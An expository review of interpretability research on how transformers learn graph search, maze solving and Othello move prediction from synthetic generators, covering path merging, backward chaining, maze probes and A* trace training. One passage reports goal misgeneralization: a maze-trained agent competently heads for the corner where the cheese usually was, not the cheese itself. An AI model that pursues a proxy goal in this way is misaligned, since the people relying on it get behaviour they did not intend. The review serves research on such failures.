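| Layer | Vertex whose set the model copies | Set at vertex 8 afterwards | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 and 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 to 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 8 | 8 |

The doubling works because the model does this for all vertices at once. By the start of layer 4, the set at vertex 4 goes back to vertex 0, so copying it into the set at vertex 8 extends that set from four steps back to eight. The right answer is then any neighbour of the start in the goal's set, which here is vertex 1. A search that moved one step per layer would need eight layers.

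The model trained on lookaheads up to 20 came close to this schedule. On 100 problems with lookahead 9, vertices on the path mostly copied from the vertex one place back in the first two layers, two places back in the third, and four places back in the fourth.

To detect path merging, the researchers reconstructed the computation separately for each problem. They first set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value, and marked an attention step as important if this noticeably lowered the score of the model's prediction or disturbed a later important step. To find what each important step depended on, they replaced a vertex label in the input with an unused one, or deleted the information about a token's position, and checked whether the match between query and key changed. Finally, they worked upwards from the first layer, accepting a step only if earlier accepted steps could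 have delivered the information it depended on.

A problem counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every vertex on the path to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The test used 2,000 problems that were not in the training data, 100 for each lookahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the trained models, but the same method did not find the algorithm in a network with random weights.

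The untrained control shows that the method doesn't find path merging in every transformer. A stronger control would be a model that solves the same problems with another known algorithm. The method also discards attention steps that are neither merges nor copies from vertices reachable from the start or goal, so it can show that a chain of merges exists, but not that the model uses only path merging. The researchers acknowledge that the model may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some problems.

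### Limits from the training range

Even in the good models, a noticeable share of path merges were not maximal, meaning that they did not combine the largest sets available at that layer. The training problems did not require every merge to be maximal, because six layers of perfect doubling would cover 32 steps and no problem that fits the input needs more than 20.

A model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12 also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing beyond. Another model with the same architecture handled a lookahead of 20, so the architecture was not the obstacle. The researchers plausibly attribute the limit to the merges that were not maximal, though they did not test this by forcing a model to make larger merges. On their account, each merge works on any vertex with any label, but the model has learned a series of merges only just long enough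 for its training problems.

The direction of search also differed between models. The model trained on lookaheads up to 20 searched backwards from the goal. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, the first and fourth layers seemed to work backwards and the second and third forwards. The researchers suggest that the direction depends on the random seed. But the two models differed in both seed and training data, and there was only one of each, so comparing them cannot show which caused the difference.

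### Backward chaining on trees

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar task and found a slower algorithm. The generator samples binary trees with 16 vertices and picks a leaf (a vertex with no children) as the goal. The model has to write out the whole path from the root to that leaf. This model also had six layers with one attention head each, but, like a chatbot, it could use only earlier positions. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

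The first layer joins the two ends of each link. A simple probe could not recover whole links from the activations before this layer, but recovered them perfectly afterwards. The model also copies the goal to the position where it makes its prediction. Each later layer finds the link leading into the current vertex and copies that vertex's parent, which moves the search one level up the tree, so five such layers can climb five levels. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining.

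They tested it with a demanding intervention. If the head in layer 3 copies in the vertex two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same vertex in that position. They swapped the outputs between such trees, and the model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps.

To find longer paths, the model also runs backward chaining from other vertices in parallel, at positions that hold no useful information, such as commas. It later joins the resulting pieces to the main one. Replacing the activations at these positions hardly changed performance on paths of up to five steps but reduced it on longer ones. Joining pieces in this way is close to path merging, so the two studies differ less than you would expect from the names of the algorithms.

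The last two layers also lower the scores of leaves and raise the scores of the current vertex's other children. In a tree with only 16 vertices, a long path leaves few vertices for side branches, so a wrong turn is often a leaf. This heuristic therefore works well on the problems where the goal is too far away for backward chaining. It would be much less useful in a larger tree with long side branches. The heuristic is an artifact of the generator, although the model's main procedure is sound for trees.

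The model trained on shuffled lists of links, but the detailed analysis covers only lists that run from the leaves up to the root, which weakens the evidence. The researchers say their preliminary observations suggest similar mechanisms for other orders, with minor variations.

### The star-graph shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes models that did not learn to search at all. In its star graphs, several arms of equal length leave the start, and the goal is at the end of one. The model has to write the path from start to goal, and only the first step involves a choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a larger pretrained one and a different type of network called Mamba on 200,000 graphs, until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often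 as random guessing would, half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five.

The failure comes from teacher forcing, the way language models normally train. When the model predicts the fourth vertex of a path, its input already contains the correct first three. Every vertex on an arm has at most one outgoing link, so the model can find the next vertex by following that link, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan checked this by supplying a random neighbour of the start as the first step. In nearly every case, the models followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

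Fixed arm lengths allow another shortcut. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracks the order in which models learn the parts of the answer. They learn the start vertex first and the goal second, because both are in the question and always occupy the same places in the answer. The models then use the link lookup to predict the remaining vertices, except the first one after the start, where accuracy stays at chance on new graphs.

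Once the lookup works, the model can learn to search only from the first step, which provides very little guidance. Suppose the correct procedure has four stages, with ten candidate operations for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations reliably gives the right first vertex, and a combination with three correct stages does no better than one with none. If training also included shorter problems, the model could find the stages one at a time, choosing among ten candidates at each stage.

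Even models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start, because every vertex on the way back has only one parent. The graphs were the same, so the output order alone made the difference. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows by construction that a single layer is enough, in principle, to write a path from goal to root in a tree.

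*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports much better results for a model trained on star graphs, but that model had several advantages. It predicted only the next vertex, so it had no later steps to look up. It could also use later positions in the input, and its training data mixed arms of different lengths and included thousands of times as many examples.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, changed such features one at a time, using models that can draw only on earlier positions. A steady supply of new graphs was not enough, as the models still failed on stars with only nine vertices. Other changes did make small star graphs learnable:

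- listing the links of each arm in order from start to end, while still mixing the arms together
- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier vertices during training
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on trees that branch repeatedly and testing on stars

The first change shows that the restriction to earlier positions is part of the problem, since it makes the order of the links matter. The last change alters the graphs but keeps the architecture and standard next-token training. In these trees, the model has to write out the side branches before the branch containing the goal, so each fork requires a smaller version of the choice at the centre of a star. Models trained on the trees could solve stars, unlike models trained on stars. All of these methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous.

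Frydenlund also found that a positive result is easy to miss. Training with a randomly chosen vertex on the arm as the goal worked on small graphs, although an earlier study had reported that it failed. Under conditions close to that study's, with a fixed training set, more possible labels and the question placed after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) isolate the effect of mixing lookaheads more directly in *The Depth Ceiling*. They trained eight-layer transformers, each on arms of a single length, to predict only the first vertex on the correct arm, which removes the link lookup. Models could learn the task with arms of three steps but not four, and adding layers or attention heads did not help. Xu and colleagues conclude that mixed lookaheads, like those in the balanced generator, act as a hidden curriculum in which models learn a step from the easy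 problems and repeat it to solve the hard ones. Their models differ from the six-layer ones in other ways, including the restriction to earlier positions, but the explanation also fits Frydenlund's results.

The training objective also matters. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary next-token training with training that also requires the model to predict later tokens. On stars with two arms, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data was added, while predicting one additional token gave 100% with half a million examples. On binary trees, where every step requires a choice, ordinary training began to work, though usually less well than multi-token training. In a simplified two-layer model of the successful case, the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the vertex before it. *Next-Latent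 Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on star graphs when the model is trained to predict its own next internal state.

### Graphs, architecture or output format?

Trees may produce backward chaining and general graphs path merging because of how many parents a vertex can have. Every vertex in a tree has at most one parent, so a model climbing from the goal needs to keep track of only one vertex at a time. In a general graph, the goal may have two parents, only one of which leads back to the start. A model that followed a single parent could then choose the wrong one, whereas a model that stored the whole set of earlier vertices would avoid this error. Backward chaining can therefore work for all trees of limited depth but not for all directed acyclic graphs.

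But the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A third study, *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025), points to another algorithm but differs in still more ways. It trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in connected graphs with two-way links and at most ten vertices. The best-studied model reached 99.4% on new graphs and showed no sign of a search that advances layer by layer. It appears to place the links in an abstract space where links that are close in the graph are close together, and then to pick links near both the current vertex and the target. An ordinary program that used this method reached 99.3%. The method is approximate, but that may be good enough for such small graphs.

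| Study | Graphs | Layers | Positions available | Output | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | Directed, mixed lookaheads | 6 | All | Next vertex | Path merging |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Binary trees, 16 vertices | 6 | Earlier only | Whole path | Backward chaining, with some merging |
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | Stars of one size | Various | Earlier only | Whole path | Link lookup, first step at chance |
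| Cohen and colleagues | Two-way links, up to 10 vertices | 2 | Earlier only | Whole shortest path | Distances between links |

Any two rows differ in more than their graphs. Cohen and colleagues' model, for instance, had only two layers, which left little room for a layer-by-layer search, whatever its training data. The rows for trees and general graphs also differ in the output, the available positions and the amount of training data.

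Theory makes one of these explanations less likely, because writing out a path doesn't force a model to search one level per layer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) constructed transformers that write out a search one vertex at a time and can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead with k layers. That is nine steps with six layers, and each further layer roughly doubles the distance. But the construction doesn't show which algorithm training would find. Their separate proof about training covers only two-layer models and assumes a carefully chosen curriculum.

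To show that the graphs decide the algorithm, an experiment has to keep everything else fixed. Ye and colleagues did this for a related task, in which a model receives a graph with two-way links and predicts, for every pair of vertices, whether a path connects them. They trained two-layer transformers on random 20-vertex graphs in which each possible link was present with probability 0.08. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, they got almost none completely right. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor additional layers fixed this, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the failure.

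The cause was training graphs in which too many connected vertices were too far apart for the model to trace the path between them. Ye and colleagues proved that each layer of a simplified transformer can triple the distance over which it traces connections, because attention uses its input three times, as queries, keys and values. Two layers can therefore trace up to nine steps, enough for a ten-vertex chain. When training graphs contain many connected pairs further apart than that, the model can't find those connections by tracing, and training strengthens a shortcut instead. The shortcut predicts that two vertices are connected if both have many links, which is usually right in random graphs but wrong when the vertices are in separate clusters.

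Ye and colleagues then removed every training graph with a distance above nine steps and trained the same standard two-layer transformer again. This time it also solved the two-chain graphs. The architecture, output and rule were unchanged, so the choice of graphs determined whether the model learned a shortcut or a procedure that works on unfamiliar graphs. The model trained on a narrower range of graphs generalized better, which one might not expect given the naïve generator's failure.

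The family of graphs can also determine whether a model needs to trace paths at all. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) points out that a model can represent each vertex of a grid by its coordinates and, if all links run in the direction of increasing coordinates, compare them to tell whether one vertex can reach another. Separate chains don't allow such a simple comparison, because a vertex on one chain can't be reached from another chain, no matter how far along it is.

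Removing too many hard graphs from the training data can hurt the model. A one-layer version of Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer can trace connections over up to three steps. When trained only on graphs with distances of up to two, it solved the shorter test chains but failed on the longer ones. It did best overall when the training graphs went up to its three-step limit but not beyond. In a related test, including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

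## Mazes: what a model takes from the maze-making procedure

A maze on a square grid is a graph, with cells as vertices and open passages as edges. Several standard procedures generate such mazes, and each tends to produce a different shape, but the task is always to find a path from start to target.

### How the procedures differ

Randomised depth-first search starts at a random cell and repeatedly opens a passage to a random unvisited neighbour. When the current cell has no unvisited neighbours, the search goes back to the last cell that has one and continues from there. Because it turns back only at dead ends, it produces long corridors with few forks.

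Wilson's algorithm starts with a single cell as the maze. It picks a cell outside the maze, walks randomly from there until it reaches the maze, erases any loops in the walk, and adds the remaining path to the maze. It repeats this until the maze includes every cell. Every loop-free maze that connects the whole grid is equally likely to result.

Kruskal's algorithm checks the walls in random order and removes a wall only if no route yet connects the cells on either side. It tends to produce short passages and many dead ends.

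Percolation opens each possible connection with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. Used alone, it can leave some cells cut off from the rest. The maze library by Ivanitskiy and colleagues can also apply it to a finished depth-first maze.

| Procedure | Loops | Routes between two cells | Typical shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | None | One | Long corridors, few forks |
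| Wilson's algorithm | None | One | No bias towards any tree |
| Kruskal's algorithm | None | One | Short passages, many dead ends |
| Percolation alone | Possible | None, one or several | Irregular, some cells cut off |
| Depth-first search with percolation | Possible | One or several | Corridors with short cuts |

Wilson's algorithm can produce every maze that depth-first search or Kruskal's algorithm can, so these three differ only in how often they produce each maze. Percolation adds mazes with loops, which the other three can never produce. An n×n grid has 2n(n−1) pairs of neighbouring cells. A tree that connects all the cells uses n²−1 of these pairs, one for each cell after the first. That leaves (n−1)² walls, and opening any of them creates a loop. On a 6×6 grid with p = 0.1, percolation opens 2.5 of the 25 remaining walls on average, and about 7% of the mazes stay free of loops.

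### A model for corridors and a model for forks

Ivanitskiy and colleagues focused on two maze-solving transformers. They trained the first, "hallway", only on forkless mazes, which are single corridors, and the second, "jirpy", on mazes with many forks. They then tested both on three kinds of 6×6 maze, using 256 of each.

Share of answers, in per cent:

| Model | Measure | Forkless | Depth-first | Depth-first with percolation |
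|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Exactly the shortest path | 38.3 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Hallway | Never crosses a wall | 54.3 | 37.5 | 49.6 |
| Hallway | Ends at the target | 87.1 | 94.5 | 92.6 |
| Jirpy | Exactly the shortest path | 38.7 | 82.4 | 70.7 |
| Jirpy | Never crosses a wall | 53.5 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| Jirpy | Ends at the target | 64.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

Jirpy scored 70.7% on mazes with percolation, which adds loops. This score is a lower bound on its accuracy, because such a maze can have several equally short paths and the test accepts only one. Its answers crossed walls slightly less often than on mazes without loops, so the added loops seem to have done little harm.

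The hallway model reached the target in 94.5% of depth-first mazes, but most of its paths went through a wall. It had learned that a path ends at the target but not how to choose a route at a fork. Even in corridors, where the only real decision is which way to step first, it chose correctly only 71.5% of the time. Guessing would give a little over half, because the start is sometimes at the end of the corridor, where only one step is possible.

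The researchers also looked for a map of the maze inside each model. For every cell and direction, they trained a separate linear probe to predict whether there was a wall, using only the activations at the marker token just before the path. In jirpy, they could reconstruct most of the maze this way, most accurately at the second layer. In the hallway model, they found no clear linear map.

This difference could come from the generator, since a model that only follows corridors has little use for a map of the whole maze, but it could also come from the models' size or training. Jirpy had about eight times as many parameters (9.6 million against 1.2 million), twice as many layers and more training data. Its training loss also counted only the tokens of the path, while the hallway model had to predict the whole sequence, including the shuffled list of connections. In a wider sweep, some models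 solved mazes well without a map that the probes could read, although the best models had one.

The other main finding came from the hallway model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised the score of the correct next token relative to the average score of the other tokens. This led them to what they call an adjacency head, a head in the last layer that attends mostly to cells one open step from the current cell and hardly at all to neighbours behind a wall.

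In a corridor, a list of connected neighbours almost solves the maze, because the next cell is the neighbour that the path has not yet visited. At a fork, the list still leaves two or three candidates. The head's rule makes sense in any maze, but this model's training data lacked the mazes that would show whether a model can do more. The evidence is also only correlational, because the researchers did not disable the head to see whether path-following broke.

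*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), which tests large language models on mazes, describes both the readable map and the adjacency heads as properties of transformers trained on mazes. But the map was found in one model and the adjacency heads in the other, and the two models were trained on mazes from different generators.

### Connection features

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, went further and changed the model's internal representation of the maze. They studied two six-layer transformers with about 19 million parameters each. Both were trained on loop-free mazes, either 5×5 with every cell connected or 6×6 with only some connected. One model, "Stan", solved 96.6% of mazes, and the other, "Terry", solved 94.3%. They differed mainly in how they represent token order. Stan learns a vector for each input position,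 while Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

The input writes each connection as four tokens:

```
(2,0) <--> (2,1) ;
```

The two cells are therefore one and three positions before the semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to one or both of these cells, which gathers the whole connection at the semicolon. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of the three Stan heads attends mainly to the "white" cells and the other two mainly to the "black" ones.

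Spies and colleagues also looked for the connections by training sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer, then using simple classifiers to find which dictionary entries indicated each connection. In Terry, each connection had one entry, while in Stan each had its own entry plus a general one that all connections shared.

The two methods agreed well for Stan. The directions its heads write into the residual stream matched the autoencoder's entries after the researchers corrected for the shared entry, and patching a head changed the entries for the cells it handles. Patching Terry's heads also had clear effects, but it was hard to tell which head did what.

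The researchers tested whether the models use these features by switching single connections on or off at every semicolon and checking whether the path changed to suit the altered maze. They used 200 examples per connection. Switching a connection on generally worked better than switching one off. In a maze that already connects every cell, an extra connection must create a loop, so a model that takes the new shortcut is solving a maze unlike any in its training data. This is some evidence that the later layers do more than follow the only available route.

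The features are weak evidence about the generator, because they restate the input and any method for solving mazes would need to record which cells connect. An artifact is more likely in how the later layers use that record. Neither maze study has worked out how its models choose a route, whereas the graph-search researchers identified path merging in theirs.

### Why maze size fixes the prompt length

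Stan failed on prompts with more connections than it had seen in training. The researchers therefore could not test switching a connection off, because that required a prompt with one connection too many. But when they added a connection inside the model, Stan's path changed accordingly in 35% of cases, so it could sometimes use an extra connection that it could not handle in the prompt.

The cause can be worked out from the generator. Every tree that connects an n×n grid has exactly n²−1 connections, at four tokens each:

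| Grid | Connections | Tokens in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 24 | 96 |
| 6×6 | 35 | 140 |
| 7×7 | 48 | 192 |

The connection lists for full 5×5 mazes all have the same length, however different the mazes look, so the start, the target and the path marker always occupy the same positions. An extra connection shifts each of them four positions later, into positions that the path occupied during training. A model with learned position vectors gets no training on a connection at position 120 if no training list is that long.

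Stan's attention fits this account. Spies and colleagues gave it a 6×6 maze whose list of connections ran to position 140. Up to position 100, the heads correctly attended one and three tokens back from each semicolon. After that, they attended five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. A full 5×5 list also ends at about position 100. The 6×6 training mazes were sparse, so their lists were presumably not much longer, though the paper doesn't give their lengths.

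Terry trained on the same kinds of mazes but didn't have this limitation, because rotary encoding represents "one token back" the same way everywhere in the prompt. In the researchers' sweep, only models with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with longer lists. So Stan's limitation is an artifact of the generator, but whether it appears depends on how the model encodes positions.

List length may also explain jirpy's strange results. It has the standard GPT design, with learned position vectors, and it trained on mazes that were dense only within 6×6 areas. Moving to full 7×7 grids lowered its score on depth-first mazes from 82.4% to 29.3%. The same move raised its score on forkless mazes, which have much shorter lists, from 38.7% to 52.7%, perhaps because longer corridors brought the lists closer to the training length. Harder routes on the larger grid could explain the drop but not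 the rise.

Because the length is fixed, a model could also find the target by its position in the prompt instead of by the marker beside it, which is the same kind of shortcut as copying from a fixed distance. Adding loops through percolation also lengthens the list, by an average of ten tokens for a 6×6 maze at p = 0.1, so a model that fails on these mazes may be failing because the list is longer rather than because the maze has loops.

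### Training on search traces

Some researchers train models to write out a search before the answer. They use A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it explores the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken from the start and the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The training text records every cell that A* adds to the list or explores, followed by the path. *Beyond A** (2024) introduced a family of such models, called Searchformer, and reports that they reproduced search traces thousands of tokens long without error on more than 90% of its test mazes.

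Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested how far this ability extends. They trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters on A* traces for 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm. The model found a valid path in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, but it solved only five of 100 problems with nothing between the start and the goal. On some of the 100, it kept generating tokens until it reached its limit of 32,000.

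A* normally produces a longer trace on a harder problem because it has to explore more cells. On new Wilson mazes, the length of the model's trace had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the true trace. On Searchformer-style mazes, which have walls in randomly chosen cells, the correlation was 0.02. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

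The rank correlations come from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group. The study also trained the same architecture on Searchformer-style mazes and tested both models on five kinds of maze. In one kind, Drunkard's Walk, a random walk digs open cells out of solid wall, leaving caves and loops.

Share of mazes with a valid path, in per cent:

| Trained on | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
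|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The Wilson model did as well on Kruskal mazes as on Wilson mazes, did worse on depth-first mazes, and solved none with an irregular layout. Trace length probably explains much of the drop on depth-first mazes. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new problems in that range, but only 35.0% with traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% with traces of 4,000 to 4,500. All these mazes came from the same generator, so the model had learned a search that worked reliably only at about the trace lengths it was trained on. Depth-first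 mazes have long corridors, so their traces would often be longer than that.

The zeros are harder to interpret, because the test problems differ from the training mazes in more than their loops. Valmeekam and colleagues place a 15×15 tree inside a 30×30 grid where every cell is either open or wall. The tree's 225 rooms and 224 passages leave exactly 451 wall cells in every training maze, so here too the prompt always has the same length. Searchformer-style mazes have at most 450 wall cells. The tree layout also never contains a 2×2 open block, whereas the obstacle-free problems are full of them. The model may have failed because of the loops, the open spaces, the number of walls or all three, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

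For the rows labelled "swapped", Valmeekam and colleagues kept the mazes and the correct paths but gave each maze the trace from a different one. The resulting models never wrote a valid trace, yet they found paths about as often as the models trained on correct traces, or much more often. A second seed for the Searchformer-style models gave the same ordering, with 86.8% for swapped traces and 64.9% for correct ones. Traces of some kind do help, since a model trained on Wilson mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of them. But a model that writes what looks like an A* search may be finding the path some other way, so the trace is poor evidence of its mechanism.

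The gaps narrowed but remained when the group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger, pretrained language model with eight billion parameters, on correct traces for 50,000 Wilson mazes. It solved 99.3% of depth-first mazes and 53.4% of Drunkard's Walk mazes, but only 6.0% of Searchformer-style mazes.

### Retraining on different mazes

No published study appears to have trained one transformer architecture on several maze generators, with several seeds for each, and compared the circuits. The training setup used by Valmeekam and colleagues comes close, but they compare accuracy and traces and don't look inside the models.

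Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, also trained separate models on depth-first mazes and on mazes with randomly placed walls. The two datasets differ in how the text describes a maze as well as in the mazes themselves, so comparing the results can't isolate the generator's effect. The training objective made a large difference on 20×20 depth-first mazes, where a model trained on next-token prediction scored 20.6% and a model of the same size trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of the sequence scored 100%. A low score on one kind of maze may therefore reflect the objective more than the generator.

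The generator also sets the goal's location. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent in mazes where the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Placing the cheese within a larger region during training helped, but the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

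Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, an image-processing network rather than a transformer. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 corner region, but they found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese wherever it was. Replacing these activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. So part of the network worked outside the training region, even though the agent also tended to head for the corner. The behavioural findings were mostly the same in over a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions.

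The closest study to the missing experiment also uses networks other than transformers. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly and so can work longer on larger mazes. It was trained on images of 5×5 depth-first mazes in which the start was always at a dead end. Given enough repetitions, it solved every test maze of this type, up to 50×50.

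The network seemed to have learned dead-end filling. This algorithm blocks any cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the target, and repeats until no such cell remains. In a maze without loops (a tree), this leaves only the path, but in a maze with loops, it leaves the loops too and gives the wrong answer. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation levels, the network's output matched the algorithm's 98.8% of the time, including its mistakes. Dead-end filling solves trees of any size, but it works on the training mazes only because their generator never makes loops.

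However, the model's accuracy on small mazes fell from 100% to 72% when the start was no longer at a dead end, whereas dead-end filling still solves such mazes. Agreement on 143,000 mazes had not revealed that the model depends on where the generator puts the start.

Knutson and colleagues then retrained the same architecture from scratch on mazes with loops. Adding percolation at p = 0.01 raised accuracy sharply across their test mazes. A 5×5 tree leaves 16 walls that percolation can open, so about 15% of the training mazes would have had at least one loop, though the researchers describe this as a tiny fraction. The retrained networks did better on mazes with loops and worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' output to any algorithm they recognised.

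## Othello and chess: random games against expert games

In next-move prediction, the players are part of the data generator and the correct prediction depends on how they choose their moves, whereas a maze has the same correct path whichever procedure generated it. If the players choose at random among the legal moves, the best prediction gives each legal move the same probability, so a model needs only the position and the rules. To predict expert games, a model must also estimate how good each move is. So if a model trained on random games and one trained on expert games have different mechanisms, that doesn't make either mechanism an artifact.

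### How the random games were sampled

This account of random games assumes that players choose evenly among the legal moves at each turn, which is one of two generators that Li and colleagues describe. The other samples uniformly from complete games, and this would change the best prediction. Suppose a position has two legal moves, and three complete games continue from the first but only one from the second. A random player makes each move half the time. In a uniform sample of complete games, the first move appears three times out of four, so a model would predict best by estimating how many complete games continue from each move.

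*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studies the same model and describes the moves as "uniformly chosen", which suggests random play. Random play is also much easier to program, because sampling evenly from complete games requires counting the games that could follow from every position, and Othello has far too many. Both methods produce only legal moves, so the ambiguity matters little when testing whether a model's top prediction is legal, but it would matter for any claim that the model's probabilities are exactly right.

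### Illegal moves and the amount of data

Li and colleagues trained the same eight-layer transformer on each set of games and checked whether its top prediction was legal in games held out from training. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the model trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained model.

The championship model was trained on only about 112,000 games (four fifths of those collected), compared with 20 million for the random-game model, so their results don't show that a model learns the rules better from random games.

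*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) compares the two kinds of data at equal size, training seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, on different amounts of each. With 20,000 games, GPT-2 trained from scratch made an illegal top prediction 17.7% of the time on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. The other six models also had higher error rates on random games. GPT-2's error rate was still 10.4% with two million random games, compared with 5.6% with the full set of championship games. With all the random games, every model's error rate fell below 0.1%. The amount of data could therefore explain the whole gap between 5.17% and 0.01%.

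The reversed ranking at equal size doesn't show that models learn the rules better from championship games, either. Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it was trained on, and experts' moves are more predictable than random ones. A model that has learned the popular replies can often produce one legal move without being able to list the others. When GPT-2 was tested on producing two moves in a row, its error rose to 28.1% after training on all the championship games and to 5.2% after training on all the random games.

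Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation by changing the random generator. They trained a new model on 20 million games that never opened on C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on test sequences that weren't in its training data, so it could not have been recalling whole games. Removing C5 is a fairly mild change, because the starting position is symmetrical and every game that opens on C5 is a mirrored or rotated copy of a game with another opening. Li and colleagues also point out that different move orders can lead to the same board. The training and test games still came from the same kind of random play.

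### The board inside the model

Li and colleagues then tried to predict the state of each board square from the models' activations, using two kinds of probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible state, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

Share of squares misread at the best layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Untrained model | Championship games | Random games |
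|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

On a 64-square board, an error of 1.7% is about one wrong square, and 9.4% is about six. The board is therefore much harder to read from the championship model, although here too the difference could come from the amount of data.

The poor results for linear probes depended on the labels. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), accuracy on the random-game model rose from 75% to 99.6%. These labels suit the rules, because a legal move depends on the same pattern of own and opposing discs whichever colour is moving. Recovering black and white from them also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts. The finding has held up in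 later work. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for a linear probe at one of the later layers, on 1,000 held-out games. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that a collection of separate probes leaves out part of the game's structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts.

Interventions showed that the random-game model uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the model's representation of one square, then took its top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the wrong and missing moves. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the change. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer.

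Half of Li and colleagues' 2,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and the model averaged only 0.06 errors on them. The model's step from board to legal moves therefore works on boards that a generator of legal games could not have produced. But the researchers put the altered boards into the model themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model would compute the right board from an unusual sequence of moves.

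Li and colleagues used the same technique to compare which squares affect the two models' predictions. They changed the state of one square at a time inside each model and measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the random-game model, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered as well, as one would expect if its predictions depended on the quality of moves. The evidence consists of a few example boards, and edits to the championship model are less reliable because its probe is less accurate. Still, the results are consistent with training one model on random legal moves and the other on moves chosen by expert players.

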